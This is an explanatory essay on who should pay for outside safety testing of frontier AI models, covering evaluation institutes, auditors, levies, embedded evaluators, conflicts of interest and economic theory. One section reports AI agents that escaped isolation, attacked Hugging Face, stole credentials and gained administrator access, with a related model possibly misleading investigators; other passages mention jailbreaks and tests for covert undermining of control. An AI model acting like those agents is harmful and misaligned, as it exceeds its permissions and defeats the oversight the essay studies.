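# Who should pay for AI safety testing: charging large developers or the public

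## What AI safety testing consists of and the ways to pay for it

AI safety testing means finding out what an AI model can do, how it behaves, and whether its developer has the risks under control. A tester might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, or check how well a company guards the files that contain the model. Testing matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies do a good deal of testing themselves, but outside testers need their own staff, equipment and methods. The public could pay for these through general taxation, or developers could pay through charges, which might fall only on companies above a certain size.

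Governments and developers now largely agree that outsiders should do some of the testing. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

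How to pay for testing is less settled. Each developer could pay its own auditor, but that is one of several options, and few people who have studied the matter regard it as the obvious one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations, found that philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund outside testing. It listed five alternatives but recommended none of them, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

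### From the first test to the audit report

Evaluation institutes, standards bodies, and private evaluators and auditors do the work of AI safety testing. Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released in 2026, illustrates the roles of most of them.

Before a release, the developer runs its own tests. An evaluation institute, a public body that tests AI models and develops test methods, may then run others. Examples include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Brundage and colleagues note that both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 provides for a 30-day government review before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC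 Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided to show its framework only to selected companies, so outsiders cannot easily judge what the review involves.

An institute also needs the developer's cooperation, because no budget lets it test a model that the developer withholds. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, but that Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, the companion model to Fable 5.1, before release.

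Private evaluators also test models and produce findings about what the models can do and how they behave. For example, METR, a non-profit, examined Fable 5.1's ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic wrote that METR's findings were consistent with its own view that the risk in this area was low.

An auditor has the wider job of checking a developer's claims and practices against a standard. In the usual audit, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, a contract first fixes the scope. The auditor then gets access that the public doesn't have, for example to training records, the model's internals, or staff for interviews, and compares the evidence gathered with criteria set in advance. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft before the board receives the full report and the public receives a summary or redacted version. Because developers keep changing their models, the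 report should also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions should expire when those conditions are no longer met.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier auditing, in their full sense of the term, did not yet exist. The closest example they cited was METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, which they counted among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

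A standards body writes the criteria for a sound test or safety practice, and it may also accredit the people who check. Few such criteria exist for frontier AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluators founded in December 2025, has a first standard, AEF-1, that requires an evaluator to disclose its conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. The White House accord has no equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor and what independence requires, so two developers could honour the same pledge with assessments of very different rigour. Although her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, the gap she describes is real.

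Researchers disagree about how to divide the work between public and private bodies, and the choice affects the cost. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes and found officials most involved where risks are severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive, and checking is expensive. In aviation, officials help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials assess only the auditors. Stein and colleagues want officials to be as involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models as they are in aviation, especially in tests that require a look inside the model, and would leave most audits of governance and security to private firms. Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditing under public oversight, because governments struggle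 to keep experts and because they want to avoid concentrating so much power in one place. Neither group measured which arrangement catches more problems. If Stein and colleagues are right, a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public employees, whose salaries somebody must fund every year. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, most of the cost would be auditors' fees.

### Shared costs and the costs of one developer

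Some of the costs of AI safety testing are shared, because the work serves every developer. For example, it might take a researcher a year to work out a reliable test of whether a model deceives its users. Testers can then run it on any company's model, and nobody can say how much of that year's work was due to Google and how much to OpenAI. The costs of developing standards, setting up accreditation schemes and training testers are shared in the same way. There are not many testers; Brundage and colleagues guess that dedicated safety evaluation employs a few hundred people full time.

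Much else in testing depends on shared work that somebody has to do first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state.

Other costs arise from one company's decisions. When a developer releases a model, someone has to spend days or weeks testing it, and when a developer makes claims about its security, someone has to check them. These costs grow with the number of releases and the depth of the inquiry. A company that releases four models a year causes more of them than a company that releases one, and can be billed accordingly.

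The two sorts of cost may therefore call for different payers. *User Fee Programs* (Lietzan, 2023), a draft report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recounts that body's 1987 recommendation on government fees. It recommended that a service funded by a fee should directly benefit the payer, and that the fee should follow the market price or, if there is none, the agency's costs. The fee need not recover the full cost where the general public also benefits significantly. A test of one developer's model fits these criteria fairly well, particularly if the developer cannot sell the model without it, but research into test methods fits them badly because there is no single recipient to bill.

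The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a similar problem by charging two kinds of fees. Companies pay for specific services, and regulated firms also pay an annual fee. AI safety testing could be funded this way too, with a charge for each test and either an annual fee or tax money for the methods behind the tests.

The line between testing a single model and shared work is blurred, though. Tests of a single model protect many people who have no dealings with the developer, just as drug review, in Lietzan's example, serves patients as well as the applicant. Testers also reuse what they built for one model when they test the next. Shared work, in turn, benefits developers as a group because an accident at one company can damage the whole industry's reputation, as Brundage and colleagues observe of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Tracing a cost to a company is therefore easier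 than deciding how much of it the company should pay.

### Six ways to pay

Who pays for testing, who picks the tester and who sets the budget are separate questions, though people often conflate them when discussing "industry-funded" testing. A developer that pays for its own audit may have chosen the auditor itself or may have had no say.

An *appropriation* is money that a legislature grants from general taxation, usually one year at a time. A *user fee* is a charge for a particular service, such as reviewing one product. A *levy* is a compulsory charge on every firm in a defined class, whether or not the firm asks for a service. In a *client-pays* arrangement, the company being examined chooses and pays its own evaluator or auditor. A *pooled fund* holds money from many firms, and a separate body spends it and chooses the evaluators or auditors. *Philanthropy* means grants from foundations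 and private donors. The table shows the usual form of each.

| Way to pay | Who supplies the money | Who picks the tester | Who sets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Taxpayers | The public body, which may use its own staff | The legislature |
| User fee | The developer that needs the service | The public body that provides it | The legislature or the agency sets the price; demand decides the total |
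| Levy | Every developer in the class | The public body that receives the money | The legislature, or the agency under a formula in law |
| Client-pays | The developer under examination | The same developer | The developer and the tester, by contract |
| Pooled fund | Many developers | The body that runs the fund | That body, within the contributions it receives |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and donors | Donors, through their choice of whom to fund | Donors |

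The categories can combine, since a levy is a way of raising money and a pooled fund is a way of spending it. A legislature could levy developers and put the proceeds into a pooled fund, or send them to the treasury and fund the testers through an appropriation. American terminology is even looser. Lietzan counts periodic charges on regulated firms as user fees, along with charges for single services, and by the government's own broad count, federal user fees totaled $571.6 billion in fiscal year 2022. Some of the statutes behind these fees fix the amount, some set a formula or a goal such as full cost recovery, and some leave nearly everything to the agency.

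Each arrangement makes the tester depend on somebody, and under client-pays it depends on the developer that hires it. Desai describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which readers then take for an endorsement of the whole system. Financial auditing has a partial remedy, a warning threshold at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees from any one client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below it, because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the accord, in equal shares, would draw about 17 percent of its fees from each, which is above either threshold.

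Public money makes a tester dependent on the government. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, yet its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. These problems are unrelated to developers' fees, but an agency that lives on fees may come to favour the firms that pay them, which Lietzan calls the classic concern. A tester funded by philanthropy does not need the developer's money, but it still needs the developer's permission to see the next model.

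Brundage and colleagues mention two other payers, insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They find insurers particularly interesting because an insurer that covers a developer loses money if the auditor gets the risk wrong.

### Size thresholds

Any plan to charge developers has to specify which ones. A size threshold is the level of revenue, spending, computing power or users above which a firm must pay. Several US texts, including California's SB 53 of 2025, combine two thresholds, more than 10^26 operations to train a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

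The operations are the arithmetic steps that computers carry out during training. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need over three thousand years to reach 10^26, while 100,000 such chips would need less than twelve days. The 10^26 figure limits the group to companies that train very large models, and the revenue condition then removes those with little income. Together, the two conditions exclude a start-up that has little income but spends its investors' money on one enormous training run, as well as a supermarket chain that has billions in sales but trains no models.

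Neither figure measures danger. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI by capability, which relates more directly to risk, but they accept that computing power and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also warn that such measures become outdated. Early rules relied on the computing power used in a model's initial training, but later training and the computing power a model uses while answering have since become more important. A small model trained on biological data could be dangerous in that field while staying far below 10^26.

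The threshold for paying can differ from the threshold for testing. A legislature could require tests of every frontier model but charge only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, in which case someone else would have to pay for testing smaller firms' models. Among the companies that must pay, the amount each owes depends on the fee base, the quantity used to calculate the charge, which might be revenue, capital spending or the number of models a company releases.

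## How AI testing is funded today

Public bodies that test frontier models have small budgets, and private evaluators depend on donations, contracts with developers, or both. Nearly all of them also rely on developers for help that doesn't appear in budgets, such as free use of the models and access to internal records.

### Public evaluation institutes

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). Sexton thinks this is too little to assess models systematically and wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has called for the same sum, as did an early draft of a federal AI bill. Agreement between such politically distant groups suggests that the shortage is real, although none of those proposing the increase had to find the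 money for it.

For comparison, the charity METR took in $13.6 million in 2025 and had an operating budget of $8.2 million, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. That profile is a machine-written summary, so the figures may be inaccurate. If they are roughly right, the US government spends about as much on its institute as METR alone raises.

CAISI has still done a fair amount of work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let the institute test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI have had such agreements since 2024. The institute also published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. However, developers take part voluntarily, and Sexton points out that they can withdraw at any time.

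The institute's purpose and leadership have changed more than its list of partners. The Biden administration created it as a safety institute. The Trump administration renamed it, and observers expected it to shift from safety towards speeding up AI. Officials then renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days as director, reportedly under pressure, and Chris Fall replaced him.

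The White House also sometimes acts without waiting for the institute's tests. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton writes that the order was not based on any systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier testing. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

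A levy on developers could have given CAISI a larger and steadier income. It probably would not have kept a director in the job or made the White House consult the institute first, because the same administration would still have controlled it. The size of the institute's budget is therefore a stronger reason to charge developers than political interference is.

Britain began on a larger scale, with an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. Its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrates what public money can buy. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the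 institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. The institute had the skill to find the fault, but more money would not necessarily have got it that version in time.

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and draws on the EU's budget. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has assisted the Office since June. The panel can issue an alert about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, which triggers the Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. These powers should make the Office less dependent on goodwill than its American and British counterparts, but they don't fund the computing a serious investigation needs.

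Public money also goes to private evaluators. METR lists the UK institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. A government can pay for testing without employing the testers, but it then has to find capable evaluators.

### Standards

Standards bodies have their own sources of income. Congress funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency where CAISI began. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) rely on subscriptions from their national members and sales of standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing standards for the EU's AI Act, get most of their funding from their members and some from European Commission grants.

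These budgets leave out the largest contribution, the time of the people who draft the standards. Their employers, rather than ISO and IEC, pay them, and large companies can spare more drafters than a university department or a consumer group can. Industry therefore already pays for a good part of standards work, and each company chooses whom to send.

A lack of money may have slowed work on the AI Act standards, which CEN and CENELEC did not finish by the Commission's April 2025 deadline, but other causes are at least as plausible. Grants could have brought in more drafters from outside industry, but dozens of national delegations would still have had to agree on a text. Frontier models present a more basic obstacle, because nobody can standardise a test that researchers have not yet worked out. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective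 Independent Verification Organizations*, write that much of the knowledge needed to design a system of independent verifiers does not exist yet. This is an argument for spending on research first.

### Donations, payments and free credits

Private evaluators have quite different rules about taking developers' money, and METR's are among the strictest. METR runs on donations and says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts.

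In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder described an earlier, more lenient policy that let those employees donate, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of METR's funding. The founder also mentioned an exception that remains today, which is that developers let METR use their models for free, both to evaluate those models and for other research. METR calls the free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter the use of a model, "significant". An evaluator that had to pay for them would need more money from donors or would run fewer tests.

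Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, takes paid work and lists it on its *Support us* page, so readers can see who has paid it and decide how much that matters. The list includes model evaluations for xAI in 2025, a small pilot of a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024, and a software engineering benchmark for METR.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how one developer compensates outside assessors. OpenAI offers all of them direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline. No payment depends on the results, which rules out a fee for a favourable finding, but assessors may still be influenced by wanting OpenAI to hire them again.

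The contract terms OpenAI published with the policy may matter more than the pay. They required an assessor to get written approval before publishing its work, and they treated what it discovered through unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. An assessor that declined payment but accepted the same terms would still have needed that approval.

Commercial firms also sell AI testing. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, for example, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many existing evaluations measure performance but omit matters such as how often a model writes insecure code. Curi attributes this partly to developers' past use of test scores to market new models. If so, the payer's interests affected which tests exist, even if no one distorted the results.

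Developers have pooled money only on a small scale. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The fund makes research grants, so it has not replaced the contracts between developers and their evaluators. At first the Meridian Institute ran it independently. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* treats that structure as a precedent, partly because an independent manager eases antitrust worries about competitors pooling money. The fund shows that rival developers will contribute to a pool voluntarily, but the total announced is less than one year of CAISI's budget.

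### The Hugging Face inquiry

The best-documented case of a developer paying towards an investigation of itself followed the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and code, by OpenAI's models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. According to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns about OpenAI's governance, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

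METR investigated, but its staff could not read that much material themselves, so they had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read it. The work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

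A version of the model that did the reading had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them or misled them. The Next Web noted that the inquiry's tool, subject and funding all came from one company.

METR could perhaps have found the money elsewhere. By Impala's figures, $400,000 is about 5 percent of METR's operating budget for 2025, so one inquiry would have strained the budget and METR could not have afforded a dozen. CAISI could pay for 37 such inquiries a year if it did nothing else. The form of the payment also mattered, because credits for OpenAI's models can't be spent on other developers' models. With cash, METR could in principle have paid for a rival developer's model to read the same messages, if OpenAI had let the messages leave the company. That would have addressed the concern about using a model to report on related models, which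 a promise from OpenAI not to interfere could not.

Nobody can tell whether the free credits influenced METR's conclusions, because no second team read the same messages at its own expense. A mild report might come from a lenient investigator or from a fair one who found little wrong, and even a harsh report might have been harsher if the investigator had no ties to OpenAI. The same problem arises whenever only one evaluator examines a developer, which is why experiments on inspectors in other industries matter so much in this debate.

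### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, two AI developers promised outside evaluators far more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to embedding evaluators within the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Amodei based the idea on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

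Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to lead the work, which includes trying to provoke the models into harmful behaviour and testing their safeguards. If Anthropic invests that minimum and spreads it evenly, it will spend $200 million a year, more than 13 times CAISI's budget. The announcement does not divide the sum into fees, staff and tools.

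Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says it would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying directly because neither exists yet. One can read this as candour about a conflict of interest, but a pooled fund would also suit Anthropic commercially, since its competitors would share the cost.

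Besides the payment, Accenture is tied to Anthropic as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on its findings, and be able to count on its funding even when the findings are unflattering. Accenture appears to fail the first condition.

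Accenture looks much better when judged by its dependence on fees. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even the whole $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of that, far below the level at which financial auditors start to worry about relying on a client. A small non-profit would come to depend on Anthropic if it took even a tenth of that sum. A rule against other business and a rule against dependence on one client therefore favour different evaluators. The forum's members, many of them small research groups, would gain from the first rule because it keeps large consultancies out.

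Anthropic widened the arrangement in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, as an evaluator and said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR has six people at Anthropic, which supplies their equipment and workspace and can require some redactions.

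OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. One of them, METR, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether models might covertly undermine their developers' control. Six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months, according to the company's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

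The fourth, Transluce, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides on each request for further access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

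| Arrangement | Who pays for the evaluator's work | What else the developer supplies | Who chose the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture investing too | Access | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Access, equipment, workspace | Anthropic |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Access | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, without payment from OpenAI | Access, computing, devices, workspace | OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
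| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer, unless the auditor declines payment | Whatever the two agree | The developer |

The last column hardly varies. Kalkar and colleagues describe a more general pattern in which developers largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays and what the public gets to read. An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer removes the developer's influence over who pays, but not over the other three.

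NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's AI safety pilot gave much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

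The assessors won some publishing rights in return. Apollo said publicly that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms seem better than those of OpenAI's earlier contracts, which required written approval, and OpenAI granted them without any change in who pays.

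Under the White House accord, six companies must each hire an auditor of their choice by 31 December, which will add arrangements of the same sort. OpenAI says its four assessors are part of how it meets its commitments under the accord, so an evaluator that takes no fee may count. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Stan. The auditor would then have somebody to report to besides the managers who hired it, but the committee would still be part of the company.

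### Donors, friends and former colleagues

Critics doubt that refusing developers' money makes an evaluator independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the links around the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil safety group with the same links to BP and Shell.

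Bak-Coleman's best point uses the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks many people would. He does not identify a finding that a donor or an AI company changed, and he says his concern is the structure and public trust in it. His map is good evidence that donors and AI companies could influence assessments through these links, but it does not show how often they do.

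In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with banking, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, while a bank cannot do the same to its supervisors.

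Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

METR replies that it takes no money from developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. On the charge that a few donors control METR, Impala's summary says that no single source provided half or more of METR's revenue in 2025, and METR's list of supporters includes general foundations as well as funders linked to effective altruism. Even a long list of donors may not bring a variety of views if many of them take the same advice. Others in the field defend the movement of staff, telling Curi that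 the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judge what its models can do. OpenAI's rules for its pilot cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The critics suspect opposite biases. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might go easy on the company, whereas one whose donors believe that AI could destroy humanity might be rewarded for alarming results. Both pressures could affect the same organisation, and nobody knows which is stronger or whether they roughly cancel out. Public money or a levy would weaken the donors' influence in either direction.

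Changing who pays for testing would do much less about auditors' friendships with developers' staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Many of the people who could fill those posts have worked for a developer, and a government institute or a pooled fund would have to recruit from the same group.

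## Economic theory on who should pay

Developers that pay towards outside testing today mostly do so by choice. Economists can offer good reasons both for compelling them to pay and for funding the testing through taxes instead. Most of these reasons come from work on pollution, accidents and financial auditing, and some fit AI better than others.

### The case for charging developers

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou argued that a business that harms outsiders does too much of the harmful activity because it doesn't pay for the harm. A factory that pays for its coal but not for the damage from its smoke will burn too much coal. If the government taxes the factory by the amount of the damage, the factory will burn less or fit a filter. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a risky model should bear the cost of the risk, including the cost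 of testing the model.

Pigou's tax falls when the factory fits a filter, whereas a testing levy based on revenue stays the same whether the developer is careful or reckless. The levy pays for testing but doesn't give developers a reason to be safer. A charge that rose with the danger of each model would do both, but the government would need a reliable measure of danger, which AI safety testing can't yet provide. For now, then, "the polluter pays" is mainly an argument about fairness. American fee policy already accepts a version of it. Under the 1987 recommendation that Lietzan describes, agencies may treat an inspection as a benefit to the company that pays for it if the inspection reduces the risks that the company imposes on others.

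A second argument is that developers know more about their models than anyone else but may not look hard enough for the dangers. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) explains why a company might take too little care. If a company spends *x* on care, an accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of spending for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The company instead minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of the company's assets, because it pays for harm only if victims sue and can't lose more than it owns.

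Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, the developer has $20 billion in assets, and there is a 50 percent chance that victims sue. The developer then expects to pay $10 billion if the accident happens, so it takes only as much care as a $10 billion accident would justify.

Regulation doesn't depend on lawsuits, but in Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how risky each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Testing individual developers would provide some of the missing information.

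Kalkar and colleagues cite Shavell's work when they argue that companies should fund independent verification, but it supports that conclusion less than it seems to. Shavell's model is a reason to make developers take care, and perhaps to make them submit to tests. It doesn't show that paying for a test makes a developer reveal what it knows, since a developer could pay its levy and still keep its training records closed.

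A company that must always pay for the harm it causes, and has no insurance, has the right incentive to learn how dangerous its activity is. This is the result of Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), as summarised in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014). Bajtelsmit and Thistle then show that insurance can destroy this incentive. Suppose an insurer charges 10 to cover a safe activity and 90 to cover a dangerous one, and a company thinks its own activity is equally likely to be either. If it stays ignorant, it can buy cover for 50. If it investigates, it will pay either 10 or 90, and a cautious company may prefer to avoid that gamble even when the investigation is free. So if insurers are to get AI developers to test, they will probably have to require it.

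Looking for dangers also takes researchers and computing power away from building the product. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, give the example of an OpenAI safety team that was due to receive 20 percent of the company's computing resources and never did. In their model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, and a regulator can investigate once the product is on the market. They find that whoever can investigate more cheaply should do most of the investigating, and that the two should usually share it when it is expensive for both, as in gene editing. Frontier AI resembles gene editing in this respect, since developers need their scarce experts for development and governments struggle to hire any.

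Figueroa and colleagues also found that the penalties that lead a regulator to act efficiently leave the firm with no reason to investigate. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so a firm that proves the harm is fined and gains nothing. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless somebody establishes the harm, in which case the fine takes all the profit. The model fits AI imperfectly, because evaluation institutes already test some models before release and developers can often fix faults afterwards. Still, it gives a good reason not to rely on developers to investigate voluntarily. A levy on developers would pay for a public body to investigate, and large developers can probably spare money more easily than researchers.

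The third argument is that developers profit from public trust. A hospital is more likely to buy an AI system that outsiders have examined, and Brundage and colleagues argue that the lack of rigorous outside scrutiny holds back the use of AI in high-stakes work. According to Lietzan, federal guidance counts "public confidence" in a business as a special benefit that can justify a fee, and gives bank deposit insurance as an example. But trust is a better reason for charging the whole industry than for charging a company for its own test, because a developer whose model fails may lose customers.

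### Why developers rarely share the cost voluntarily

Developers may not pay for testing together without a law, even if they would all gain from it. Suppose a suite of tests for deception costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of five developers. The suite is worth 20 to them in total, but none of them will buy it alone, because they would pay 10 for something worth 4. A public body could charge each firm a levy of 2, build the suite, and leave every firm 2 better off.

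| Who pays for the suite | Gain to each firm that pays | Gain to each firm that doesn't | Total gain to the five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so there is no suite | – | 0 | 0 |
| One firm pays 10 | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| Three firms pay 3.33 each | 0.67 | 4 | 10 |
| All five pay 2 each under a levy | 2 | – | 10 |
| Taxpayers pay 10 | – | 4 | 20 |

Three firms could voluntarily split the cost and each come out slightly ahead, and if any of them dropped out there would be no suite. But every firm would rather be one of the two that pay nothing and gain 4, so all five may wait for the others to pay. The Frontier Model Forum's small fund is a rare exception.

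The example is a strong argument for compulsion, but it doesn't show that developers should pay. The five firms do best in the last row, where they and the taxpayers together gain 10, the same as under the levy. The example also assumes that all firms value the suite equally. A firm that valued it at only 1 would lose 1 under the levy and could reasonably object.

### The case for general taxation

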